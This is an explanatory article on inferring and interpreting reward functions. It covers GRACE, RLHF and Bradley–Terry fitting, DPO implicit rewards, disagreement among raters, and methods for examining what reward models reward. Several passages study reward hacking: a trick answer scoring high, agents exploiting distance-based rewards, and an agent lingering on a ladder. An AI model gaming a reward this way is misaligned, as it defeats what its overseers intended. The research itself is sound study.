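In GRACE, a language model reads some expert demonstrations and writes a set of candidate reward programs. GRACE scores each program on whether it gives high rewards to the expert's states and low rewards to states from other behaviour, such as random actions. It then shows the language model a good program and the states that program got wrong, and asks for a corrected version. GRACE keeps the best programs for the next round. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent can then train on the best program, and any new behaviour it produces is added to the non-expert examples.

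The researchers tested GRACE on BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with instructions such as "go to the red ball". They compared it with training on the true reward and with GAIL, a method that trains a neural network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's and uses the network's output as the reward. GAIL had 2,000 demonstrations for each task and GRACE had 8. Averaged over the 20 tasks, agents succeeded 71 per cent of the time with GRACE's rewards, 47 per cent with GAIL's and 68 per cent with the true reward. GRACE did at least as well as GAIL on every task. When a single reward program had to cover many tasks, the success rates were 92 per cent with GRACE, 31 per cent with GAIL and 95 per cent with the true reward.

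An agent can do better with an inferred reward than with the true one because the true reward in BabyAI arrives only at the end of a task, while GRACE's programs often reward the agent for getting closer. On a task where the agent had to open a door in a given location, success rose from 39 per cent with the true reward to 100 per cent with GRACE's. But GRACE did less well on some of the three new tasks that Sapora and colleagues invented so that the language model couldn't have seen them. In one, GRACE's agent opened the door that matched a key only 35 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the true reward. In another, no agent managed to sort two balls into the right rooms.

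They also tried four simulated bodies that have to learn to move, from a standard set called MuJoCo. The figures are average returns under the true reward, and GAIL and a related method, AIRL, had 200 demonstrations each:

| Body | Trained on true reward | GRACE with GPT-4o | GRACE with Qwen3-Coder | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,106 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 2,229 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
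| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 6,085 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 5,921 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

GRACE clearly fails to match the other methods on the humanoid, although Sapora and colleagues say that it consistently matches or beats them. They suspect that the language model can't reason well about the long lists of numbers that describe such a complicated body. On a third benchmark, AndroidWorld, they used GRACE to train agents on three tasks in a phone's clock app, such as setting a timer, and report the results as learning curves.

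The programs are often as readable as promised. One BabyAI reward gives 100 when the target is directly in front of the agent, and otherwise 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance to the target. A reader can see a possible loophole, because an agent that stood next to the target without facing it would collect 0.5 at every step. With the discount of 0.999 used in the experiments, this would total about 48 over a full episode of 100 steps, less than the 100 for finishing the task. Without a time limit it would total 500, and the agent would do better never to finish. If the reward were a neural network, this loophole would be very hard to find by looking at the weights.

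The reward for the hopper is code too, but much harder to understand. It adds and subtracts multiples of numbers called "feature 0", "feature 1" and so on, with no indication of what part of the body they measure. A comment describes one line as a bonus for negative values of feature 0, but the line does the reverse. The program as a whole subtracts 2.5 from the reward when feature 0 is −1, but only 2 when it is +1. The reward works well enough to train a good hopper, but someone who relied on the comments would misunderstand what it rewards.

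GRACE can also infer the wrong goal from the expert's behaviour. In a task where the agent had to open two doors in the right order, it often proposed a reward that ignored the order. In the sorting task, it sometimes rewarded picking up and dropping both balls, wherever they landed. These rewards fitted the demonstrations, because an expert who opens the doors in the right order also opens both doors. Sapora and colleagues say that such mistakes are easy to fix by adding an example of the wrong behaviour. Someone must first notice the mistake, which is easier when the reward is twenty lines of Python but still requires knowing what the expert was trying to do.

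## Fitting a reward model to human preferences

Nobody can write a short program that recognises a helpful answer, and expert demonstrations cover only a few of the things people ask. But most people can say which of two answers they prefer, so developers of language models collect many of these choices and fit a neural network, called a reward model, to them. Training a language model with the reward model's output as the reward is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

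### From choices to a number

OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT, an early model that followed instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the company hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs to compare. To build the reward model, the researchers took a language model and replaced its last layer, which picks the next token, with one that outputs a single number. Another AI can also judge the responses, and *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) lists several projects that work this way.

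The number gets its meaning from the Bradley–Terry rule, which statisticians have used since 1952. If responses A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the rule gives the chance that a judge prefers A as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is the logistic function of the difference in reward. It is also the assumption we made about apples and pears, namely Boltzmann rationality at a temperature of 1. If A has a reward of 2 and the alternative has a reward of 1, A has a 73 per cent chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the network to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible.

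Adding 10 to both rewards changes nothing, because 12 and 11 also give 73 per cent. The added constant can be different for every prompt, so if a poem gets a reward of 5 and a piece of tax advice gets 1, we can't conclude that the poem is the better answer. Doubling the rewards to 4 and 2 raises the figure to 88 per cent. But a large gap means only that judges choose consistently, and they might agree almost unanimously about a trivial spelling mistake while splitting evenly over a serious question.

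InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time. If they all had the same preferences and every pair was equally hard, each of them picked the better response about 84 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.6. But they might instead have made few mistakes and had different preferences. We can't tell which from the rate of agreement, and the Bradley–Terry rule treats both mistakes and differences in preference as noise.

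### Training on the fitted reward

Developers then train the language model to get high rewards, with a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. For a prompt x and a response y, the new model π should maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

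The best possible π has a simple form:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model writes A 20 per cent of the time and B 80 per cent, and the reward is 2 for A and 1 for B. The new model should write A about 40 per cent of the time if β is 1, and 97 per cent of the time if β is 0.2.

The formula also bears on whether reward creates abilities. A response that starts with a probability of one in a million needs a reward about 14β higher than the alternatives to reach even odds. With a strong penalty, training mostly shifts probability among responses the model was already fairly likely to write.

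### Reading the reward back out

We can also run the formula backwards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged it to get

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't affect any comparison and we can drop it. The rest is the implicit reward, the reward that would turn the starting model into the new one. In our example with β at 1, A went from 20 to 40.5 per cent and B from 80 to 59.5, so their implicit rewards are 0.70 and −0.30. The original rewards were 2 and 1, so the gap is 1 in both cases.

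Developers can therefore skip the separate reward model. They can put the implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry rule and adjust the language model directly to fit the judges' choices. Rafailov and colleagues tested this on models with up to six billion parameters and found it at least as effective as the usual procedure.

But an implicit reward is often less reliable than an explicit one for judging new answers. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds from the same language models, with the same data and loss. In one experiment, the preferred responses agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit models still ranked them perfectly, while the implicit ones were right only about 2 per cent of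 the time.

That is far worse than guessing, because of how each model computes its reward. An explicit model scores its internal representation of the whole response, which is similar for "Yes, I agree" and "Sure, that's my view". An implicit reward is calculated from the probabilities of particular tokens. Raising the probability of "Yes" as the first word lowers the probability of other first words, such as "Sure". Training can therefore lower the reward of a paraphrase of the preferred answer and raise the reward of a paraphrase of the rejected one.

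The researchers also tested both kinds on more realistic data, with these average accuracies:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit (%) | Implicit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat answers | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat answers | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Maths | New maths answers | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Maths | Maths answers in a different form | 98.8 | 51.5 |
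| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit models did much better in the third row, and Razin and colleagues leave explaining this result to future work. So implicit rewards generalise worse mainly when the wording changes but the subject stays the same.

Razin and colleagues found that an implicit model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them. This counts against another explanation for the weakness of implicit models, that they must learn to do both. The test was a puzzle whose solution is a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. The implicit models told right routes from wrong ones 99.3 per cent of the time but never wrote a right one.

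### Judges who disagree

Suppose a third of the judges rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each judge is consistent, but two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The pooled preferences form a Condorcet cycle.

No set of rewards can reproduce this. A would need a higher reward than B, B a higher reward than C, and C a higher reward than A. The best fit gives all three the same reward, and so predicts that every comparison is a coin toss. The same is true if each response wins its comparison 70 per cent of the time. (If everyone judges every pair, that can happen only if some individual judges are inconsistent too. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three results, so the three percentages can't add up to more than 200.)

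We would also get three equal rewards from judges who didn't care, so someone inspecting the reward model couldn't tell whether the judges were indifferent or sharply split three ways.

Disagreement can distort the rewards even without a cycle. Suppose 60 per cent of judges rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others. But if judges compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives C a reward of 0, A 1.24 and B 1.55. It predicts that judges will choose A over B only 42 per cent of the time, though they actually do so 60 per cent of the time. B gets the highest reward because it wins 70 per cent of its comparisons overall, while A wins 60 per cent.

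This way of ranking is a voting rule called the Borda count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that it can fail to pick an option that would beat every other option head-to-head. If we remove C, which is nobody's first choice, A gets the higher reward. The reward for an answer therefore depends partly on which other answers the developers showed the judges. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly notes that a model trained on pooled labels from unrepresentative contractors follows an implicit rule for combining the contractors' views rather than society's preferences.

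*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows why a better network can't solve this. A reward model first turns each response into a list of features and then scores the features, so two responses with the same features must get the same reward. The paper splits the model's excess loss, meaning how much worse it predicts the judges than a perfect predictor would, into two parts. Embedding loss comes from treating different responses as the same. Agreement cost comes from preferences that can't be fitted by giving each response a single score, even when the model can tell the responses apart.

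The three-way cycle shows how embedding loss can turn into agreement cost without changing the total. If the features don't distinguish A from C, the two merge into one response, which B beats exactly half the time. This hides the cycle, and all the loss is embedding loss. Richer features that distinguish all three responses reveal the cycle, and all the loss is then agreement cost.

In experiments with synthetic data and with real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose as the features became more detailed. Dong and colleagues report that the total of the two was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. I doubt that this follows from their theory. If the more detailed features keep every distinction the simpler ones made, a model can ignore the extra detail, so the best achievable total can't get worse. The rise at high levels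 of detail probably comes from how the rewards were fitted. Separating the two is still useful because it shows that some of a reward model's errors would remain however well its features described the responses.

### Means that look like ends

A reward model can be wrong even when it is fitted to the choices of a single judge with consistent preferences. Suppose someone picks vegetables over ice cream. They may like vegetables, or they may dislike them but want to be healthy. In the second case, an assistant should look for healthier ice cream, but a reward fitted to the choice only assigns a high value to vegetables.

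*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyses what happens when a fitted reward conflates terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, with instrumental goals, which they want for what they lead to. In the terms we used for the corridor, it conflates reward with value. A judge who watched two clips of the corridor would prefer the one where the agent moves towards the coin, although that step earns no reward.

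We can think of their three-state example as applying for research grants. An agent spends most of its time waiting for a funding round. It earns 0 while it waits, and the wait has a 1 per cent chance of ending at each step. The agent can then write an application, which earns −1 per step. If it submits the application, it gets a grant worth 100 and goes back to waiting. The best policy is to submit at once every time. A full round then takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step.

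Now suppose judges compare single steps, and prefer whichever leads to the state with better prospects. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a Bradley–Terry fit then recovers the value function instead of the reward. In our example, the fitted reward would be 0 for waiting, about 97 for writing and about 99 for getting the grant. An agent that maximises this reward will never submit anything, because writing forever earns about 97 per step, while submitting and then waiting earns an average of about 2. Under the judges' true reward, the agent earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

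In this example, even a fitted reward that is 97 per cent true reward and 3 per cent value would keep the agent writing. Potential shaping avoids this problem because an agent gains nothing from it by standing still, whereas the fitted reward gives the agent more reward for every step it stays.

Marklund and colleagues describe a similar result from a 2018 experiment, in which an agent learned to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from a fitted reward. To finish the level, the agent had to use a ladder to reach a key. The fitted reward was high as the agent moved up the ladder, and it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

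The theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem wherever the real goal is hard to reach repeatedly and a step towards it is easy to repeat. The problem is therefore less worrying for a model like InstructGPT, which wrote one response and then got its reward, than for an agent that works on a task for days.

### When a small error becomes a large one

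Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons that come from the same source as its training data but weren't used in training. A good score on this test can be misleading, because training the language model changes the responses that the reward model has to score.

Suppose half of a starting model's answers are good, with a true reward of 1, and nearly all the rest are poor, with a true reward of −1. The reward model scores all of these correctly. But one answer in a thousand contains a trick that makes the reward model give it 10 when its true reward is −10. The reward model misranks only about 0.2 per cent of random pairs, and its scores have a correlation of 0.82 with the true rewards.

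According to the fine-tuning formula, training with β = 1 would raise the trick's share of answers from 0.1 to 93 per cent and lower the average true reward from about 0 to about −9.3. With β = 10, the penalty would keep the trick below 0.3 per cent, but mainly by limiting how much the model learns, so good answers would rise only from 50 to 55 per cent.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as this pattern, in which the fitted reward correlates with the true one on the starting model's behaviour, yet optimising it leaves the true reward lower than before. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri and colleagues prove that a low enough average error guarantees good behaviour after optimisation. But for any fixed level of error, however small, they prove that on some training distributions a reward model can achieve that error and still lead to very bad behaviour.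 They show that similar problems remain when developers penalise drift from the starting model.

Our example illustrates both halves of this result. If the trick had appeared in one answer in ten million instead of one in a thousand, its share of answers would have reached only about 0.14 per cent, even with β at 1. But a developer who tested the reward model on only a few hundred ordinary answers would probably not see the trick in either case, so they couldn't tell the two cases apart.

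A reward model's accuracy on a test set is therefore a limited guide to its usefulness. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several experiments in which more accurate reward models didn't necessarily produce better language models. One remedy is to collect new comparisons from the language model as it changes and fit the reward model again. InstructGPT's developers describe this as an option, although most of their comparisons came from models not yet trained on the reward. In our example, judges would soon see the trick in nearly every answer and could mark it down if they recognised it as a trick.

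## Finding out what a fitted reward model rewards

Developers would rather find such a trick before they use the reward model to train a language model. They could train a trial model and see what it does, but this is expensive, and if the trial model behaves badly, they can't tell whether the reward model or the training caused this. Some researchers therefore study the reward model directly. The simplest methods only compare its scores for different inputs, while others examine the calculations that produce the scores.

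### Small environments

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) began *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* with an easy case. An agent moved around a small grid to reach a goal block, which appeared in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The true reward was 1 for reaching the block and 0 otherwise. They trained a network to predict this reward from two images of the grid, one from before each step and one from after.

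They then made saliency maps, which show how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. The true rule uses the first image to locate the block and the second to check that the agent is on it, but the maps showed that the network relied mainly on the second. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned to output 0 if a goal block was visible in that image and 1 if not. This works in training because an agent that reaches the block covers it.

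To check, they made some images by hand. The network's output was close to 1 when the image had no goal block, close to 0 when it had two and the agent was standing on one of them, and a large negative number when it had many. So the network was rewarding the absence of a visible goal.

But in a grid with two goals, agents trained on this reward did almost as well as those trained on the true reward, because covering one block still scored higher than covering neither. Michaud and colleagues point out that the reward would fail badly if the grid contained an object that made the goal blocks disappear, because the agent would head for that object.

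A saliency map can suggest what a reward depends on, but not whether that dependence will affect an agent's behaviour. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) raises similar doubts about saliency maps of game-playing agents, and tests people's inferences from the maps by changing the game.

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, make a learned reward easier to read by rewriting it. Potential shaping never changes which policies are best, so they search for the potentials that produce the simplest equivalent reward. One of their measures of simplicity is the reward's average absolute value. In a ten-by-ten grid, their method turned heavily shaped rewards back into something close to the original reward of 1 at the goal.

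But the simplest reward isn't always the one the designer wrote. In our three-cell corridor with a discount of 0.9, the simplest equivalent by this measure gives −0.09 for walking into the wall, −0.19 for going back from the middle cell, and 0 for everything else, including taking the coin. Its average size over the four possible steps is 0.07, compared with 0.25 for the original. Someone reading it would learn that detours are bad but not that there was a coin. Jenner and Gleave recommend showing people several versions, each simple in a different way.

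Their method helped less with rewards fitted to demonstrations or preferences, which often still looked noisy afterwards. They think much of this noise reflects real errors in the learned rewards, because shaping couldn't remove it.

Another approach is to show people what would have changed the reward. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) describes a program that generates pairs of short trajectories from the same starting state and gives the average reward for each. The program looks for pairs that are similar but have very different rewards. If a car gets 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving towards the other lane, a person can guess that the reward function penalises swerving.

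Wehner and colleagues tested this on a reward learned from demonstrations in a simulated burning building, where the agent had to rescue people and reduce the fire. They used a small neural network in place of human readers, training it on 800 of these pairs and measuring how well it predicted the rewards in new ones. The correlation was at most 0.60, so the predictions accounted for no more than 36 per cent of the variation in reward. They acknowledge that they haven't shown that the pairs help people, and that they tried only one reward in one environment.

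If we know the correct reward, we can measure how far a learned one is from it. The EPIC distance, from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), is zero for two rewards that differ only by shaping and scale. It also bounds how badly the best policy for one reward can do on the other, and calculating it doesn't require training a policy. EPIC ignores how the environment works. *STARC* (2023) proposes distances that take this into account, and finds that they can track the worst-case loss much more closely.

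When the correct reward is unknown, these distances can still compare two fitted rewards, or a fitted reward with one reconstructed from a trained model, but they can't show that either is right.

### Scoring every one-word answer

A reward model for language can score any text, so researchers can try a very large number of answers and see which score best. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten open reward models that had done well on RewardBench, a public test. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens and those built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000, including parts of words, emoji and fragments of computer code.

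They report four main findings. Models trained for similar purposes differed considerably. One developer's Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to words like "love", "wonder" and "hope", while the same developer's Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest. The lowest scores differed even more. The Gemma-based model gave them mostly to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based model mostly to fragments of code.

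The scores were also skewed, with most tokens scoring low and a few much higher, so the models separated good answers from very good ones more clearly than bad from very bad. This may suit training to maximise the score, but it is less suitable for steering a language model away from the worst answers.

When the researchers asked for the worst thing instead of the best, the ranking didn't simply reverse, and some answers, such as "impossible", scored well on both questions. On average, the scores became more sensitive to differences between negative words, though only five of the ten models showed this clearly. Christian and colleagues compare this to choosing between two holidays, where people look mainly at the attractions if they have to pick one and at the drawbacks if they have to cancel one.

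Finally, common words tended to score higher than rare ones. This might be because positive words are more common in English, so the researchers controlled for how positive each word was. The effect then remained in only two models for the "best thing" question and five for the "greatest thing", but in eight for the "worst thing".

To compare the models with people, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of things, people and concepts. Its 12,515 users had made about 1.8 million choices. A model put two randomly picked items in the same order as the users about 65 per cent of the time on average, and in the same order as another model about 78 per cent of the time. The users ranked the universe first, while the models ranked it 320th on average.

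More disturbingly, the users ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average, out of more than 7,000 items. The researchers suspect that training for harmlessness caused this. If the names of social groups appear mostly in answers that judges rejected, a reward model may learn to give the names themselves low scores. The website's users weren't a representative sample of the public, but that could hardly explain such a large gap.

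The method's main weakness is that it covers only one-token answers, since a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens already allows more than 16 billion two-token answers. For longer answers, the researchers used the network's gradients to guide a search, which doesn't guarantee finding the highest-scoring answer. One high-scoring result ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" A language model trained on this reward might never write this, because the penalty for drifting from its starting point would discourage it. So the search shows what the reward model favours, but we can't infer from it alone what a language model would learn.

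### Values from the base model

The difference between "love" and "freedom" was part of a broader pattern. A follow-up paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), compared ten leading reward models on 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. It used lists of words that psychologists had already sorted by the values they express. "Agency" words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, while "communion" words, such as "friends" and "relationships", concern ties to other people.

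On the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On the negative questions, both differences reversed. The effect sizes (the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread) were between 0.40 and 0.43. If the ranks followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.4 would mean that a random result from the higher group ranked above a random one from the lower group about 61 per cent of the time.

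On average, the Llama-based models' ten highest-scoring answers included more communion words (3.67) than agency words (2.33), while the Gemma-based models' top ten had five communion words and no agency words. On a second list, of moral words, the Llama-based models ranked authority and fairness higher for positive questions, and the Gemma-based models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity higher. The results for negative questions were less consistent.

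These reward models started as language models, so the researchers looked for the same difference in the language models. They checked how likely Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B were to write each word in answer to the same questions. The difference appeared in both the versions trained to follow instructions and the base models, which were trained only on general text, so it existed before anyone fitted a reward model to preferences.

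They also calculated an implicit reward, the one that would turn the Gemma model into the Llama model. The usual formula compares log-probabilities, which exaggerates differences between words that neither model would ever write. If a meaningless token has a probability of one in a trillion in one model and one in a million in the other, its implicit reward is nearly 14, more than almost any sensible word would get. The researchers therefore multiplied each difference by the token's average probability:

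score = ½(p + q)(log q − log p)

where p is the token's probability in the Gemma model and q its probability in the Llama model. The meaningless token now scores about 0.000007.

For the "greatest thing" question, the token with the highest score was "Freedom", at 0.50. "Love" scored −0.39, lower than everything except a formatting mark. The researchers repeated this for all 21 pairings of the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models they had, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" every time, and the gap generally grew with the size of the models.

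To check that the score could detect a real change in values, Christian and colleagues trained a Gemma model to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". When they compared it with the original model, using the same prompt format as in training, all ten words ranked highest.

Preference data might still have overridden what the base models had learned, so the researchers trained their own reward models. They started from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same settings and data for both. They trained one pair on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection, and others on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons from a separate collection, Unified Feedback.

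In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed during roughly the first third of training. The Gemma-based model came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama-based one came to score words like "families" higher. After that, the rankings stabilised and the remaining gap persisted. Across all the runs, the collection the comparisons came from made little difference. The number of comparisons mattered more, and it took about 100,000 to remove most of the gap.

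Even that didn't always remove the differences between reward models built on different base models. One built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and still differed clearly from both of the others after 100,000 comparisons. Another developer's Llama- and Gemma-based reward models remained far apart after more than 630,000 comparisons. That developer's training method deliberately preserved the base model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its values, but the researchers didn't test this separately.

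A reward model reflects more than its raters' preferences. When two models learn from the same comparisons and one ranks "freedom" above "love" while the other does the reverse, the raters can't be the source of the difference. Raters compare whole answers to ordinary requests, which leaves many other comparisons open. The network extends the raters' choices to these cases using what it learned from text. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from the top of a Llama-based model's list that its raters prized freedom.

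This also weakens the idea that training on preferences corrects whatever a language model picked up in pretraining. The usual drift penalty already keeps the language model close to its starting point. If the reward model began as the same base model, the reward may also favour the values picked up in pretraining.

### Splitting up the score

Token search reveals which answers score well, but not how the network arrives at the scores. Reward models are in one way easier to take apart than ordinary language models, which produce a separate output for every token in the vocabulary. A reward model produces only one number,

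r = w·h + b

Here h is a list of numbers that the network has computed by the end of the response, w is a list of weights, and b is a constant. To get w·h, we multiply each number in h by the matching weight and add up the results.

The list h is itself a sum, because each component of the network adds its own output to a running total. If h = h₀ + h₁ + … + hₙ, then

r = w·h₀ + w·h₁ + … + w·hₙ + b

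Suppose w is (2, −1) and three components add (1, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 1) to h. Their contributions to the reward are 2, −3 and 3, which add up to 2. The total, (3, 4), gives the same reward, because 2 × 3 − 4 = 2. Real networks also rescale h before computing the reward, but for any one response this multiplies every contribution by the same factor, so we can still split the reward exactly.

We can now say how much the twentieth layer added to a score, but not what was good in the answer. Researchers try to find more meaningful parts with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a list like h as a sum of a few active features, out of many thousands. People or other AI models then read the passages where a feature is active and give the feature a label, such as "computer code". The reward again splits into contributions, now one per feature, but only approximately, because the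 rewriting loses some information.

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) avoid this loss by calculating the reward directly from the features. They cut a Llama model off halfway through, passed its activations at the last token into a sparse autoencoder, and made the reward a weighted sum of the features. The version built from the eight-billion-parameter Llama has 65,536 features, but at most 192 are active for any response, so each score is exactly the sum of those features' contributions.

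GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote the labels. A feature labelled as calculations and programming had a positive weight, and one labelled as harmful actions and advice had a negative weight. Building a reward model this way needn't make it less accurate. The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, slightly above GPT-4.1 (72.3) and a conventional reward model from Skywork (71.8). When the researchers started training with random features instead of the autoencoder's learned ones, the score fell to 68.4.

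They also tested whether they could use a feature to control the reward. They found the feature most closely associated with safe answers in one dataset, changed its weight, and scored responses from another. The rewards for good answers to safety questions rose, while other rewards hardly changed.

This result is limited evidence of what the feature means. Changing a feature's weight can't affect a response in which the feature is inactive, so the result mainly shows that the feature is active in good answers to safety questions and rarely elsewhere. The feature might represent safety or the phrases assistants use to refuse politely.

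Another problem is that training on preferences changed the half of the Llama model that feeds the autoencoder, but not the autoencoder itself. The features in the finished reward model may therefore differ from those the autoencoder originally found. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) objects more generally that such methods learn features separately from the reward, so the features may not be the ones that matter to people's preferences.

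### Contribution and cause

The components with the largest contributions are not necessarily the ones that matter most. Nadaf (2026) tested this with *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models, on two models with eight billion parameters each, one from Skywork and another called ArmoRM. Each model has 32 layers, and each layer has an attention component, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP, which processes the information at each token. The last MLP ranked highly by contribution far more consistently than any other component. In each of three categories of question, it was among the top ten components for at least 192 of 200 pairs of responses.

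Nadaf then used activation patching, which means running the model on the better of two responses but replacing one component's output with the output it gave for the worse response. If the reward changes a lot, the component has a large causal effect on the score. Nadaf ranked all 64 components by this effect and compared the ranking with the earlier one.

A component's contribution to the reward was not a reliable guide to its causal effect. The average rank correlation between the two was −0.26 for the Skywork model and −0.03 for ArmoRM, but it would have been near 1 if contribution were a reliable shortcut for estimating causal effect. For one pair of responses about helpfulness, the last MLP in the Skywork model had the largest contribution, 5.6, but almost no causal effect. The first MLP had the largest causal effect, about 30, although its contribution was unremarkable.

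It makes sense that early components can have large effects while contributing little directly. A component that helps the network recognise words may add nothing to the reward itself, but every later component depends on it. Nadaf also suggests that late components have little effect because others compensate for them. That can't explain the last MLP's small effect, because only the rescaling and the final weighted sum come after it. Perhaps this MLP contributed about as much to the worse response as to the better one, in which case swapping its outputs would change very little.

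Patching can also mislead about causes. In the Skywork model, better and worse responses about helpfulness differed by only 6.4 points on average, so a change of 30 from one swap is suspiciously large. It suggests that the swap produced a combination of activations that the network would never produce by itself. The library includes a check for this problem.

These correlations come from only one pair of responses in each of three categories for each model. They are a good reason not to treat a contribution as a cause, but they are too few to show how often the two differ. Nadaf's software can also calculate how strongly each feature of a sparse autoencoder pushes the reward up or down, but Nadaf has not yet run that experiment.

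### Whether a label is right

Most labels begin with a list of the words or passages that activate a feature most strongly, which can be misleading. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) describes a feature that is active on "think", "values", "formula" and "must", but also on common function words. The paper therefore calls the feature's link to the language of procedures and evaluation suggestive, and doesn't claim that the feature causes any reasoning.

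Zhang and colleagues' feature for "ethical considerations" has a similar problem. Of the three passages they print for it, one warns against asking for sensitive information by email, another proposes discussing equality and respect, and the third only invites the user to ask more questions. The label may be right, or the feature may respond to the helpful tone assistants use when they give advice or refuse a request.

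We could find out which of the two interpretations is right by writing new passages for which they make different predictions. One could be a blunt philosophical argument about privacy, and another a friendly offer of more help with a recipe. If the feature is active for the recipe and inactive for the argument, the label is wrong. A label that fits only the passages it came from is no more informative than a reward inferred from behaviour and then used to explain the same behaviour.

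Rewording a response without changing its meaning provides another check. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) studies cases in which such rewording changes a reward model's preference, and traces them to unstable features. If a feature labelled "factual accuracy" switches off when we paraphrase a correct answer, it must depend at least partly on the wording.

Interventions can also test a label if the label predicts a specific result. *SteerRM* (2026) starts with pairs of responses that differ in format or style, finds the features that differ between them, and suppresses those features in an existing reward model. If the features represent only format, the model should lose its preference for bullet points, for example, but still prefer a correct answer to a wrong one. If it also became worse at recognising correct answers, the features must represent more than format.

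An AI model can label thousands of features, but someone has to check its judgement. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), GPT-5 described the features of groups of responses that reward models had memorised to different degrees. Its descriptions of the groups differed clearly in one preference dataset but were much harder to tell apart in another, and the paper calls its overall conclusions tentative.

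A feature's activation is only a number, just as a reward is, so someone still has to work out what it stands for before labelling it. Splitting a score into 192 labelled contributions therefore requires interpreting 192 numbers instead of one.

The smaller problems can still be easier to solve, because people can test a feature's label on texts that they can read and change. Michaud and colleagues successfully interpreted their grid network this way. They guessed from the saliency maps that it was rewarding the absence of a goal, and it then behaved as they expected on images unlike any in its training. They didn't need to interpret the numbers inside the network any further, because they could see whether an image contained a goal. The same test is much harder for the label "ethical considerations", because people would first have to agree on which passages count as ethical.

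## Inferring what a trained language model was rewarded for

The methods in the previous section need access to the reward model, which people outside the company that trained a chatbot rarely have. They may still be able to prompt both the chatbot and a version from before its reward training. They can then use inverse reinforcement learning to estimate the reward from the two versions' answers. They give both versions the same prompts, treat the later version's answers as an expert's choices and the earlier version's as the options the expert rejected, and search for a reward that explains the difference.

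### The first reconstructions

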